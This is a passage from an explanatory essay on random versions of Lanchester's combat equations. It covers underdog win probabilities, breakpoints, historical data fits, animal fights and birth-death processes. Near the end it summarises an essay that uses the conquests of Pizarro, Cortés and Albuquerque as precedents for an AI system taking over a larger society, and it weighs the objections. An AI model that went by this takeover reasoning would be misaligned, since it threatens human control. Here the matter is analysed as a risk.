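or e^(2t) = √x, and so e^t = x^(1/4). The number of fighters left at that point is x divided by x^(1/4), which is x^(3/4).

The three-quarter power depends on the lead growing exactly as fast as the forces shrink. Turner shows that in other random processes of this type, where the two rates differ, the power can take any value between 1/2 and 1.

By the same argument, the battle lasts about a quarter of the natural logarithm of x, plus a random amount that doesn't depend on size. For 100 against 100 at Osipov's kill rate, half of all battles end within about 45 of his time units. In the deterministic version, each side still has about 16 men fighting at that point.

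The number of survivors varies a lot from battle to battle. Kingman and Volkov found its probability distribution in the limit of large forces. Applied to 100 against 100, this distribution gives between about 23 and 43 survivors in half of all battles, and ten or fewer in only about one in twenty. Near-mutual destruction, which the deterministic equations predict, is therefore unusual. It happens only if luck stays almost perfectly balanced throughout the early fighting, when each loss has its largest effect.

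### When the average leaves the deterministic curve

Klemm compared Lanchester's curve with the average of the random model at each moment of a square-law battle. The averages obey Lanchester's equations, apart from one correction. Some battles finish early, and their winners still count towards the average size of their force although they have stopped killing anyone. Lanchester's equations assume that every unit in the average is still firing, so they usually overstate the losses.

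The correction is close to zero until a noticeable share of battles is over. Klemm found the difference negligible for the first half of the deterministic battle's duration, and largest at the end and when the forces are evenly matched. In one of Klemm's examples, 40 units fight 40 that are twice as effective. The stronger side has 28.3 survivors in the deterministic model when the weaker side reaches zero. The random model's averages at that moment are 28.1 for the stronger side and 3.2 for the weaker. The weaker side's chance of winning is below 1%, so those 3.2 units are mostly in battles that are still going on.

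The difference is larger in an even fight. Suppose two forces of 15 each stop fighting as soon as one side is down to three. In the deterministic model, both sides reach three together. In the random model, each side has an average of 5.8 left at that time.

Klemm concluded that a random model adds little when the forces are large and not close to parity. That is fair for averages, but the underdog can have a real chance of winning even when the average is accurate. In the table below, the average numbers of survivors come from Williams and McIlroy and count the survivors on whichever side wins. The chances come from Kingman's formula.

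| Starting numbers | Survivors, deterministic | Average survivors, random | Smaller side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 against 8,192 | 0 | 904 | 50% |
| 8,184 against 8,200 | 512 | 915 | 41% |
| 8,160 against 8,224 | 1,024 | 1,059 | 19% |
| 8,064 against 8,320 | 2,048 | 2,024 | 0.03% |

In the third row, Lanchester's figure for the survivors is within 4% of the random average, yet nearly one battle in five goes to the side that would be certain to lose under his model. The square root of the total number of fighters is 128 in every row, and the smaller side's deficit is half of that (64) in the third row and twice that (256) in the fourth. With more than 8,000 fighters on each side, this increase in the deficit cuts the smaller side's chance of winning from nearly one in five to about one in 4,000.

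## What if luck strikes a whole force at once?

Large underdogs have the tiny chances given by the square-root rule only if randomness is independent, meaning that luck affects each unit separately. Fog, a surprise attack, a broken code, or a weapon that performs much better or worse than expected can affect a whole force at once. This shared randomness doesn't average out across units.

### An uncertain effectiveness ratio

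The simplest model of shared randomness draws the effectiveness ratio r at random once, at the start, and keeps it fixed for the whole battle. Suppose the natural logarithm of r follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. The logarithm is useful here because it puts units that are three times as good and units that are a third as good equally far from parity. With σ = 1, r lies between 0.37 and 2.7 about two times in three. With σ = 1.5, the range is 0.22 to 4.5.

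Under the square law, a large force outnumbered three to one needs r above 9 to win. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so with σ = 1 the force needs luck 2.2 standard deviations above average, and it wins about 1.4% of the time. With σ = 1.5 it wins about 7% of the time. These chances are the same whether a thousand units face three thousand or a million face three million. With independent luck alone, even 100 units would beat 300 equal ones less than once in 10³⁸ battles.

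| Outnumbered by | r needed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 | 5% | 21% | 29% |
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 0.3% | 8% | 18% |
| 3 to 1 | 9 | 0.0006% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 10 to 1 | 100 | practically 0 | 0.0002% | 0.1% |

Under the linear law, a force outnumbered three to one needs only r above 3 to win, and the chance of that is 14% with σ = 1 and 23% with σ = 1.5.

Real battles contain both kinds of luck. In a close battle under the square law, the luck of individual kills has about the same effect on the result as an uncertainty in the logarithm of r with standard deviation

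2·√((1/x + 1/y)/3)

which follows from the formula for θ. For 100 against 110 this is 0.16. Its square adds to σ² in the usual way. The next table does this for a smaller force whose enemy is 10% larger, with a modest shared uncertainty of σ = 0.2 (r is usually between 0.82 and 1.22).

| Forces | Independent luck only | Both kinds of luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 11 | 35% | 36% |
| 100 against 110 | 12% | 23% |
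| 1,000 against 1,100 | 0.008% | 18% |
| 10,000 against 11,000 | practically 0 | 17% |

Shared luck hardly matters with ten units, but with a thousand it accounts for nearly all of the underdog's chance. When σ = 0.2, shared luck and the luck of individual units are equally important at about 67 units a side.

What the percentages mean depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the source were weather, which changes from battle to battle, the small force would win about 1.4% of its battles, or one in seventy. But a misjudged weapon is equally good in every battle. In that case, 1.4% describes how uncertain people are before the first battle, and whoever wins that one will probably win the next one too.

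The figures for heavily outnumbered forces also depend on the far end of the bell curve, where evidence is scarcest. If some physical limit kept r below 8, a large force outnumbered three to one would have no chance, however uncertain r was below that limit.

### Conditions that change during the battle

Karmeshu and Jaiswal (1986), in *A Lanchester‐type model of combat with stochastic rates*, let the kill rates jump between two values at random moments. They derived exact expressions, in transformed form, for the averages and variances of the two forces over time. Using a test based on mean squares, they also found that the random shocks tend to destabilize the system.

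One of their special cases has kill rates that fluctuate very fast relative to the length of the battle. How fast conditions change matters a great deal because shared luck can average out over time, though not across units. If conditions change ten times during a battle and each period counts equally, their combined effect has a standard deviation about a third as large as if one set of conditions lasted throughout. The averaging is less complete under the square law, where the early periods count for more.

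McLennan-Smith and colleagues simulated changing conditions in a battle of 350,000 attackers against 200,000 defenders. The attackers lose an average of 1.5 men for every defender lost, but this exchange ratio drifts at random from day to day, with a slow pull back towards its average. Without the drift the attackers always win, and they have about 50,000 men left (350,000 − 1.5 × 200,000). Independent luck would change almost nothing in forces of this size. With the drift, the attackers sometimes lose, and they lose more often as the drift gets stronger. (The paper's abstract has it the other way round, but a side that starts from certain victory can only become less likely to win.)

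In the two sample battles that the paper describes in detail, the first few days decided the winner. Strong drift also let the attackers win sooner and with fewer losses. Their victories took 9 days on average and left them with 110,000 men, compared with 18 days and 51,000 men when the drift was weak. So shared luck improves the weaker side's chances of winning, whether or not it is the smaller side.

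The size of the shared part of luck in real combat is hard to establish. Perry (2009), in the Australian defence research report *Application of Black Scholes Complexity Concepts to Combat Modelling*, borrowed from the Black–Scholes model in finance, which treats the rest of the market as a source of random shocks proportional to a share's price. The resulting prices are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Perry added a similar term to Lanchester's equations to represent the wider environment, and predicted that casualties would also be log-normal.

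About 1,500 historical casualty figures fit this log-normal pattern closely. A typical figure is 1,800 casualties, and about two-thirds of the figures lie between 240 and 13,000. But much of that spread must arise because some battles are far bigger than others. Perry replies that force sizes follow a different distribution, so the log-normal pattern comes from the fighting itself. That is weak evidence, because multiplying many varying factors together tends to produce a log-normal distribution. The casualty figures are compatible with large shared shocks, but they can't be used to estimate σ.

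### When a side gives up

Few forces fight to the last unit, and the point at which a side stops fighting is called its breakpoint. Adding breakpoints changes only which states are absorbing, so Brown's recursion still works. Jaiswal, Sangeeta and Gaur (1995) used a Markov chain to calculate the chances of winning, the number of survivors and the duration of combat under different rules for ending it.

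The effect on the underdog depends on the rule. Under precautionary surrender, the two-ships-behind rule from *Discrete Lanchester attrition models*, three ships that face four must sink the next ship, which happens with probability 3/7. That leaves three on each side and an even chance, so the three win with probability

3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14

or 21.4%. In a fight to the finish they win 26.0% of the time. The missing 4.6 percentage points are battles in which the three lose a ship first and recover from two against four.

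Such recoveries matter more in larger fleets. In a fight to the finish, a very large fleet that starts one ship behind has almost an even chance of winning. Half the time it sinks the next ship and draws level, and it wins half of those battles, which contributes 1/4 to its chance. The other half of the time it falls two ships behind, but that deficit is trivial for a very large fleet, so it still wins nearly half of those battles, which contributes nearly 1/4 more. The surrender rule removes this second contribution, so the fleet's chance of winning falls to 1/4.

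Numerical evidence in the same paper suggests that the fleet's chance of winning tends to 1/3 if it holds out until it is three ships behind. In very large fleets, the lead moves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, so a fleet that starts one ship behind and surrenders when k behind wins with probability (k − 1)/(2k). This formula gives both limits, and it gives 45% for k = 10.

Military models more often use a breakpoint based on the fraction of a force that has fallen. Helmbold (1971), in the RAND report *Decision in Battle*, noted that several models then in use for evaluating air weapons included breakpoint assumptions. Unlike precautionary surrender, which lowers the underdog's chances, a fractional rule that is the same for both sides raises them. Four units beat six equal ones 13.9% of the time in a fight to the finish, but 19.5% of the time if each side gives up after losing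 half its units. If each side instead surrendered when two units behind, the four would lose before any fighting began. For 100 against 110, the smaller side's chance rises from 12% to 17% if both sides stop at half losses, and to 23% if they stop at 30% losses.

This happens because a fractional rule shortens the battle without changing the balance between the sides or Lanchester's predicted winner. With fewer losses, luck has less chance to average out, so an underdog with a lucky start can win before the stronger side recovers. Early quitting still prevents comebacks, but many of those would have been by the stronger side. Under precautionary surrender, by contrast, the underdog starts partway to defeat because of its initial deficit.

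Lappi, Pakkanen and Åkesson (2012), in *An Approximative Method of Simulating a Duel*, used a half-losses rule for infantry platoons in work for the Finnish army's combat simulator. In their example, 26 soldiers whose shots each have a 3% chance of hitting fight 30 soldiers whose shots each have a 2% chance. By the square law, the smaller platoon is stronger (1.5 × 26² = 1,014 against 30² = 900). In the Markov chain with one loss at a time, the smaller platoon would win about 65% of fights to the finish and about 62% under the half-losses rule. The rule slightly lowers the smaller platoon's chances because that platoon is the favourite.

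The breakpoint has a much bigger effect when the two sides tolerate different losses. If the smaller force gives up after losing a fraction f of its units and the larger after losing a fraction g, the smaller is the favourite under the square law when

r > (y/x)² × (1 − (1−g)²) / (1 − (1−f)²).

Suppose the larger force gives up after losing 10% and the smaller one fights to the last unit. The second factor is then 0.19. A force outnumbered two to one needs r above 0.76 instead of 4, so it beats an enemy of equal quality. A force outnumbered three to one needs r above 1.71 instead of 9. Like shared randomness, this advantage doesn't shrink as the forces grow. Conversely, a small force that gives up easily needs much better units than the square law suggests.

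### Kill times that are not memoryless

In *The validity of assumptions underlying current uses of Lanchester attrition rates*, Ancker and Gafarian (1987) examined modellers' beliefs about how Lanchester's equations, the memoryless model and models with general kill times are related. They found that many of the prevailing beliefs were wrong.

In a battle of one against two, with memoryless kills and equal units, the lone fighter wins one time in six, or 16.7%. Its chance drops to 7/54, or 13.0%, if every kill takes two steps, such as finding the target and then hitting it, and each step has a memoryless wait of half the usual average. The average time to a kill is the same, but very short waits are rarer, and the lone fighter needs two quick kills in a row.

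If both sides have the same kind of kill time, waits that are more irregular than memoryless ones help the weaker side. When each wait averages either 0.2 or 1.8 times the normal value, with equal probability, the lone fighter's chance rises to about 19%. More regular waits help the stronger side, as they did in Williams's duel between marksmen.

One side's kill times can also be more regular than the other's. Gafarian and Manion (1989), in *Some Two-on-Two Homogeneous Stochastic Combats*, studied two marksmen against two, all of whom would take the same average time to kill a target that didn't shoot back. Marksmen on one side fire ten shots per unit of time, each with a 10% chance of killing, while those on the other fire just over one, with a 90% chance. The memoryless model gives both sides an even chance of winning, but the side with many weak shots wins 58.9% of the time. One of its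 shots may kill almost at once, whereas the accurate marksmen usually need most of a firing interval before they can kill.

Gafarian and Manion also simulated battles as large as 100 against 50 and found that the memoryless model's percentage error grew with the size of the forces. The head start probably explains this, because in a large battle many units fall before the slow, accurate side has fired its first round, and under the square law an early lead grows. A small force that relies on a few careful shots may therefore do worse than its average kill rate implies.

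Exact results are hard to compute. The calculations for two against two took two to three hours on a mainframe, and *A fast approximation of homogeneous stochastic combat* (1995) describes exact solutions as practically impossible beyond four against four. This difficulty is one reason the memoryless model has remained the standard.

### The three-to-one rule

Military planners have long used a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Taken literally, the rule means a defender can expect to hold out against an enemy up to three times its size, so its assumptions about the forces' quality matter.

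The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, distinguishes three versions of the rule: at three to one, the attacker suffers a third of the defender's losses, the same number of losses, or the same percentage of losses. Under the square law, these versions imply very different defenders, with r equal to 1, 3 and 9 respectively. The first corresponds to a 1958 US Army manual, the earliest source the institute could find, and the third to a 1992 RAND version for a defender in prepared positions. Three to one is the break-even ratio only if r = 9. If r is 1 or 3, a large attacking force with that advantage is practically certain to win, provided that luck is independent and both sides tolerate the same percentage of losses.

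Kress and Talmor (1999), in *A new look at the 3:1 rule of combat*, examined the rule with Markov-chain versions of Lanchester's equations that include breakpoints. Liang and Zhong, in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, follow the approach of an earlier stochastic study, apparently Kress and Talmor's, and report a conclusion that agrees with it. Whether three to one is enough depends on how effective the defenders are relative to the attackers and how many losses each side will tolerate.

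Liang and Zhong used the square law to model a battle of 60 attackers against 20 defenders. If both sides tolerate the same fraction of losses, the break-even value of r is 9. If the attackers give up at 30% losses and the defenders at 50%, it falls to 6.12, which matches the formula for unequal breakpoints. With equal tolerance, the random model favours the attackers when r is below 9 and the defenders when it is above 9. With the unequal breakpoints, it still favours the defenders at some values of r below 6.12.

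Their "winning probability" compares how likely each side is to be at its breakpoint at a given moment while the other is still above its own. It isn't the chance of eventually winning the battle, and it moves towards 50% as time passes, whichever side is stronger. A 50% value late in the battle therefore doesn't mean that the overall odds are even.

The results are also the same for any number of attackers, as long as the ratio stays at three to one, because of how the model treats randomness. In a Markov chain with independent kills, the variance of a side's losses over a short time is proportional to the number of enemies firing. Liang and Zhong make it proportional to the product of the two forces' numbers, so the random part of the losses grows as fast as the forces do. Their derivation starts from individual soldiers, but it gives each soldier the whole force's chance of suffering a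 loss and then adds up the variances, which makes luck behave as if the whole force shared it.

With independent luck, the defenders' chances depend heavily on the size of the forces. Suppose the defenders have r = 8, just short of break-even, and both sides fight to the finish. Twenty defenders hold off 60 attackers about 37% of the time, and 200 hold off 600 about 11% of the time. For 2,000 against 6,000, the chance is around 0.003%.

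An attacker also needs a larger margin of safety when luck strikes a whole force at once. If r is exactly 9 and luck is independent, an attacker facing 2,000 defenders needs a ratio of about 3.06 to 1 for a 90% chance of winning. If 9 is the middle estimate of r, and the logarithm of r has a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker needs about 4.1 to 1. With a standard deviation of 1, it needs 5.7 to 1, and making both forces larger doesn't reduce that ratio.

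## Do real battles and animal fights behave like the models?

The chances calculated so far depend on Lanchester's assumptions about how fast units kill. Testing those assumptions requires records of both sides' numbers and losses at many moments during a battle, which are rare. Starting and final totals aren't enough, because a suitable choice of r makes either law fit the totals of any single battle.

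### Iwo Jima

Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, applied the square law to the American capture of Iwo Jima, a Japanese island fortress, in February and March 1945. American records give daily casualties. About 54,000 American troops landed at the start, 6,000 more on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. The only usable figures for the Japanese are 21,500 troops at the start and practically none at the end.

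Engel estimated the American kill rate by dividing the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American troop numbers, which gave 0.0106 Japanese per American per day. He used that rate to calculate how many Japanese should have been left on each day, then divided the American losses by the sum of those numbers to get the Japanese kill rate, 0.0544 Americans per defender per day. The ratio of the Japanese rate to the American rate, r, was therefore about 5. The Americans committed 3.4 times as many troops as the defenders had, and if they had all landed at once, the defenders would have needed r above 11.5 to win.

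Engel judged by eye that the calculated American numbers matched the real ones. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, measured the match and found an R² of 0.994, which means the model accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the data. The model still fit when Samz revised the landing schedule in *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's Law”* (1972).

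But other laws also fit Iwo Jima well. Stymfal got an R² of 0.903 from the linear law, and above 0.99 from a fairly wide range of formulas that are neither linear nor square. Once the reinforcements are ashore, the number of Americans in action falls along a smooth curve, which many formulas with two adjustable rates can follow. The daily Japanese numbers came from the model itself, so half of the theory went untested. When Stymfal calculated the Japanese kill rate separately for each day, it fluctuated and drifted downwards, although Lanchester assumes it is constant.

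### Kursk and the Ardennes

Daily figures for both sides became available in the 1990s for two large battles of the Second World War, the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and Kursk in July 1943. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, fitted a general formula that contains both of Lanchester's laws:

daily losses = rate × (enemy numbers)^p × (own numbers)^q

The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has p = q = 1. The logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1, so a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they do with disease, for example. If this law held in battle, each side would lose a fixed percentage per day whatever the size of its enemy. An outnumbered force of equal quality would then have about an even chance of winning, provided both sides gave up after the same percentage of losses.

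Bracken combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and guns into one measure of strength, in which a tank counted as 20 soldiers and a gun as 40. He used ten days of the Ardennes campaign and concluded that the linear law fitted. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. His best fit, in Stymfal's account, had p = 0 and q = 3, so enemy numbers made no difference. Wiper, Pettit and Young fitted a random version of the model to the same campaign. According to Das's *The Artificially Intelligent Deeply learned from Historical Battle data* (2019), they preferred the logarithmic law or a mixture of it with the linear law.

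Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained why these studies disagree. No combination of p and q fits the data well, and many fit about equally, so small changes in method move the best fit a long way.

| R² for each law | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American numbers | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Ardennes, both sides | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
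| Kursk, all combat units | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, only units fighting that day | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |

The Iwo Jima row looks much better than the others partly because its test was easier. It compares running totals, which change slowly, while the other rows compare daily losses, which can triple from one day to the next.

*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) is the source of the figures for Kursk, and it also describes an analysis by Lucas and Dinges that split the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the German withdrawal. With separate kill rates for each phase, R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. But it was also 0.8 for a model that left out the armies' numbers and used only the average losses in each phase. Losses depended heavily on what the armies were doing, and daily changes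 in their numbers explained almost nothing more.

Under the square law, a side should lose fewer men for each enemy it removes as its numerical advantage grows. But Pincombe and colleagues found that at Kursk, the Soviets tended to lose more men per German lost on days when they outnumbered the Germans more heavily. The correlation between the two ratios was 0.70, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

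One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting, so large numbers and heavy losses occur together without one causing the other. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, but they did find something like Lanchester's mechanism in the ammunition records. Soviet losses had a correlation of 0.89 with the tonnage of German small-arms ammunition fired that day multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers. This is the linear law for unaimed fire, with ammunition in place of shooters. But the tonnage fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in the fighting.

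The models may therefore go wrong by assuming that every soldier fires. That is reasonable for a gunfight of three against four, but not for a battle between armies of hundreds of thousands. A stochastic model has the same problem if it calculates kill rates from headcounts.

### How often the outnumbered side won

Even if the laws describe the course of a battle badly, the random model could still give roughly the right chances of winning. Large collections of battles can help test this. The table below combines two, one from the Dupuy Institute's 2019 test of the three-to-one rule on its division-level database and one from the institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019). The number of battles is in brackets.

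| Attackers per defender | Attacker won, 1904–1991 | Attacker won, 1600–1900 | Square law, shared luck with σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.49 | 22% (9) | 54% (13) | 31% |
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% (77) | 54% (81) | 44% |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% (150) | 56% (71) | 54% |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% (123) | 63% (38) | 61% |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% (56) | 50% (16) | 66% |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% (53) | 57% (7) | 69% |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% (48) | 100% (5) | 72% |
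| 3.50–3.99 | 77% (30) | 0% (2) | 75% |
| 4.00–5.99 | 65% (66) | 75% (4) | 79% |

Independent luck can't produce anything like these figures. Most of these forces numbered in the thousands or more, and if 9,000 men fight 10,000 equally good ones under the square law, the 9,000 win less than once in 10³⁵ battles. With equal units, the attacker's share of wins should jump from almost 0% to almost 100% as the force ratio passes one. But in the twentieth-century battles it climbs slowly, and in the earlier ones it hardly climbs until the attackers have a large advantage.

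The last column shows that shared randomness can match the twentieth-century figures, but only if the logarithm of r has a standard deviation σ of about 4. That would put r above 55 or below 1/55 in about a third of all battles, which is hard to believe of soldiers with broadly similar weapons. Under the linear law, σ = 2 gives the same column, and r would be above 7 or below 1/7 in the same share of battles. *Optimal Deployment* (2024), which uses the Iwo Jima kill rates to work out how many troops to send, lets each side's rate vary by 20%, equivalent to a σ of only 0.28.

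The most likely reason σ is so large is that attackers choose their battles. A general with fewer men usually attacks only with some other advantage, such as better troops, better ground or surprise. A general with four times the enemy's numbers may have gathered them because the defences are strong. Both habits flatten the curve. The Dupuy Institute gives the attacker's choice as one explanation for the 1600–1900 pattern, along with the selection of battles and the lack of regular trained armies. So the 42% in the second row is the win rate for outnumbered attackers who chose to attack, and it doesn't apply to a small force that is forced to fight.

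The percentages also depend on what counts as a battle. When the institute removed 102 twentieth-century engagements that included only limited attacks, the success rate of attackers with 0.50 to 0.99 men per defender rose from 42% to 52%.

The Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019) reports that in the Arab–Israeli wars between 1956 and 1973, outnumbered attackers won 13 of 17 engagements, while attackers with three to six times the defenders' numbers won only 3 of 11. Israel probably did most of the attacking in the first group and most of the defending in the second. If so, the 13 wins reflect an advantage in quality that persisted from battle to battle, rather than 13 separate strokes of luck.

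Whole campaigns show a similar tendency. In the Dupuy Institute's *Analysis for Force Ratios using the Campaign Data Base (CaDB)* (2024), attackers who had no numerical advantage won 14 of 21 campaigns. The most lopsided was Suomussalmi, in the Soviet–Finnish war of 1939–40, where the winners had three men for every ten opponents.

Casualty figures also fail to support the square law. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites a historical rule in which an attacker's casualties rise with the force ratio to the power 0.685, so doubling the ratio means about 60% more casualties. Lanchester's equations predict fewer casualties as the ratio rises. The Dupuy Institute plotted force ratios against the ratio of losses and found mostly noise, with similar results before and after 1900. Lanchester had argued that modern weapons replaced one law with another, so the results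 should differ between the two periods.

*Combat Models and Historical Data*, a study of the US Civil War, models the chance of winning without kill rates, using only each side's ability to keep fighting after losing a given fraction of its men. This is the breakpoint again, and it may be closer to how battles are decided than a fight to the last unit.

### Ants and chimpanzees

Staged animal fights avoid some of these problems because an experimenter can set the number of animals on each side, repeat the fight, and stop either side from choosing when to attack.

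Plowes and Adams (2005), in *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law*, set groups of fire ants against each other in different numerical ratios and counted the dead. The deaths showed that a group's fighting strength grew roughly in proportion to its size, as in the linear law, rather than to the square of its size. Lanchester's reasoning about swords and axes would suggest this result, because ants grapple at close quarters. It means that a small group is at less of a disadvantage than the square law predicts.

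Terrain can also change which side has the advantage. Lymbery and colleagues (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, first pitted a few strong infantrymen against many weaker ones in the video game *Age of Empires II*. They then staged fights between large Australian meat ants and small, invasive Argentine ants. In both cases the strong fighters did better on cluttered ground than in the open. Obstacles move the fight towards the linear law, as the doorway did for the lone fighter. These results are the clearest experimental support for a prediction about small forces.

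The evidence from chimpanzees concerns decisions to fight. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) describes experiments in which wild chimpanzees heard a stranger's recorded call. A model based on the square law predicted how willing they were to approach. It also implied that they should enter a fight between groups only if they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to 1. The successful prediction supports the idea that chimpanzees act as if numbers matter greatly, but nobody counted casualties. Chimpanzees also choose their battles, so a record of their natural fights would contain few attacks by the smaller side, and those few would probably be unusual in some other way.

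The ant experiments come closest to a controlled test, but they mainly measured deaths. They therefore provide evidence about the laws that supply the random model's rates, but only indirect evidence about how often the weaker side wins.

### Pizarro at Cajamarca

On November 16, 1532, Francisco Pizarro and about 168 Spaniards ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the town square of Cajamarca, in what is now Peru. Atahualpa had come with several thousand followers and left a much larger army outside the town. The Spaniards captured him and killed a great many of his followers, by most accounts without losing a man.

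If there were 5,000 followers, each a Spaniard's equal in an open fight to the finish, the square law would give the 168 Spaniards a chance of winning of less than one in 10^5,000. For an even fight, each Spaniard would have had to be nearly 890 times as effective as a follower (r = (5,000/168)²). So luck in individual kills can't explain the result, and something must have made the Spaniards far more effective.

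The required r depends heavily on the kind of fighting and on when the larger side gives up, so we can't conclude that a Spaniard was worth 890 Incas.

| Effectiveness ratio needed for an even fight, 168 against 5,000 | Both sides fight to the last | Larger side flees after losing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 886 | 168 |
| Linear law | 30 | 3 |

The conditions at Cajamarca were much closer to the bottom right of this table than the top left. Atahualpa's followers could not use their numbers in a walled square full of panicking people, and most carried light weapons or none. The Spaniards had steel swords, armour, horses and a few guns, and they attacked without warning. Once they held Atahualpa, the army outside did not attack. An r of 3 is plausible for armoured horsemen against people on foot. The victory is therefore strong evidence that superior effectiveness, surprise and the capture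 of a leader mattered, but we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

Selection complicates the inference further, because people remember Pizarro for having won. In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba lost about half of his roughly 110 men in a battle with the Maya at Champotón. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four of the expedition's members ever reached Mexico City. If 40 small expeditions each had a 5% chance of a spectacular success, the chance of at least one would be 87%, and histories would focus on that one. Selection can therefore make a one-in-twenty success look inevitable, but it can't explain a success that had a chance of one in 10^5,000. The luck behind a remembered victory must therefore be luck that the whole expedition shared, such as arriving during a civil war.

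Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, drew a lesson for AI from these conquests in the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Besides Pizarro, it covers Hernán Cortés, who brought down the Aztec empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that three such successes within a few decades are too many to put down to luck. The invaders' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so, and they were skilled at exploiting local divisions. An AI system with similar advantages might therefore gain power over a much larger society without being vastly superior in every way.

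Critics of this reading point to disease. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico during the conquest, and an epidemic had probably reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killing the previous ruler and setting off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Albuquerque in this way. But Albuquerque took ports and forts, not a populous inland empire, so his success is weaker evidence about conquering a whole society.

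Local allies also change the force ratio. Cortés lost hundreds of Spaniards when he fled the Aztec capital in 1520, and he took the city the following year with tens of thousands of native allies. Counting only the Spaniards makes his force look far smaller than it was. Kokotajlo treats recruiting allies as part of the invaders' skill, which is fair, but it means the invaders' force was no longer small when they won.

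The three successes are also less independent than they look. The invaders came from neighbouring kingdoms in the same generation, with similar ships, steel and methods. If those gave them a high r, it was high in all three cases, much as one army's quality carried over from battle to battle in the Arab–Israeli wars. Their repeated success is good evidence that the advantage was real, but it is harder to say how often such an advantage is enough, because Córdoba and Narváez had much the same steel and methods and failed.

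## What changes when the small side can multiply?

Cortés made up for his losses by recruiting allies, but in the battle models above, a force can only shrink. A force that can add units, whether by recruiting, breeding or copying, can survive without destroying its enemy if it gains units faster than it loses them.

The simplest model of a force that can multiply is the linear birth-death process. The lecture notes *Introduction to birth-death processes* (Geritz, 2011) define it by two constant rates. Each unit independently makes new units at rate λ and dies at rate μ, so a force of n units gains units at a total rate of λ·n and loses them at a total rate of μ·n. The reproduction ratio R = λ/μ is the average number of new units that one unit makes before it dies.

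The enemy appears in this model only through μ. For example, if y enemy units fire blindly into an area, Lanchester's law for unaimed fire gives each unit a death rate of b·y, however many other units there are. Under aimed fire, however, a larger population spreads the same shots over more targets, so a population may need a minimum size to survive.

Baake and Wakolbinger (2015), in *Feller's Contributions to Mathematical Biology*, trace the modelling of populations as random processes to a 1939 paper by William Feller. Feller noticed the apparent paradox that a population whose average size keeps growing can still die out, which is impossible in the matching deterministic equation. Kendall (1948), in *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process*, then solved the model completely, including the case where the birth and death rates change over time.

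### The chance of dying out

Let q be the extinction probability for a population that starts with one unit. The first event is either a death, with probability 1/(R+1), or a birth, with probability R/(R+1). After a death the population is extinct. After a birth there are two units, each in the same position as the original one, and both of their lines must die out, which happens with probability q². So

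q = 1/(R+1) + R/(R+1) × q²

which rearranges to

(q − 1)(R·q − 1) = 0.

The two solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R. If R is 1 or less, 1/R is at least 1, so extinction is certain. If R is above 1, the extinction probability for a single starting unit is 1/R. The solution q = 1 would mean that even a million units with R = 2 were sure to die out. With n independent units at the start, all n lines must die out, so the extinction probability is (1/R)^n.

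| R | From 1 unit | From 10 units | From 50 units | Units needed for a chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |
| 1.01 | 99% | 91% | 61% | 463 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 0.9% | 49 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 1.7% | practically 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 | 7 |

Making both sides of a battle ten times larger reduced the underdog's chance of winning, but a population with R above 1 is always more likely to survive if it starts larger, because each extra unit is another independent chance to found a lasting line.

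The same formula is standard in other fields. In epidemiology, *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives 1 − 1/R as the usual estimate of the chance that one infected arrival starts a major epidemic, where R is the average number of people one case infects. *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* (2023) uses the version for n starting units to describe dividing cells.

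Pressure too weak to eliminate a large population can often eliminate a small one. Cutting R from 2 to 1.1 raises the extinction probability of ten units from 0.1% to 39%, but a thousand units remain practically certain to survive until R falls to about 1. *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance* (Alexander and MacLean, 2020) reports this effect in bacteria. At antibiotic doses that still favoured resistant cells over ordinary ones, a single resistant cell was very unlikely to found a population. The paper suggests that doses too low to clear a large resistant population may therefore still stop one from getting started.

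### Most of the danger comes early

The chance that a population starting with one unit is extinct by time t is

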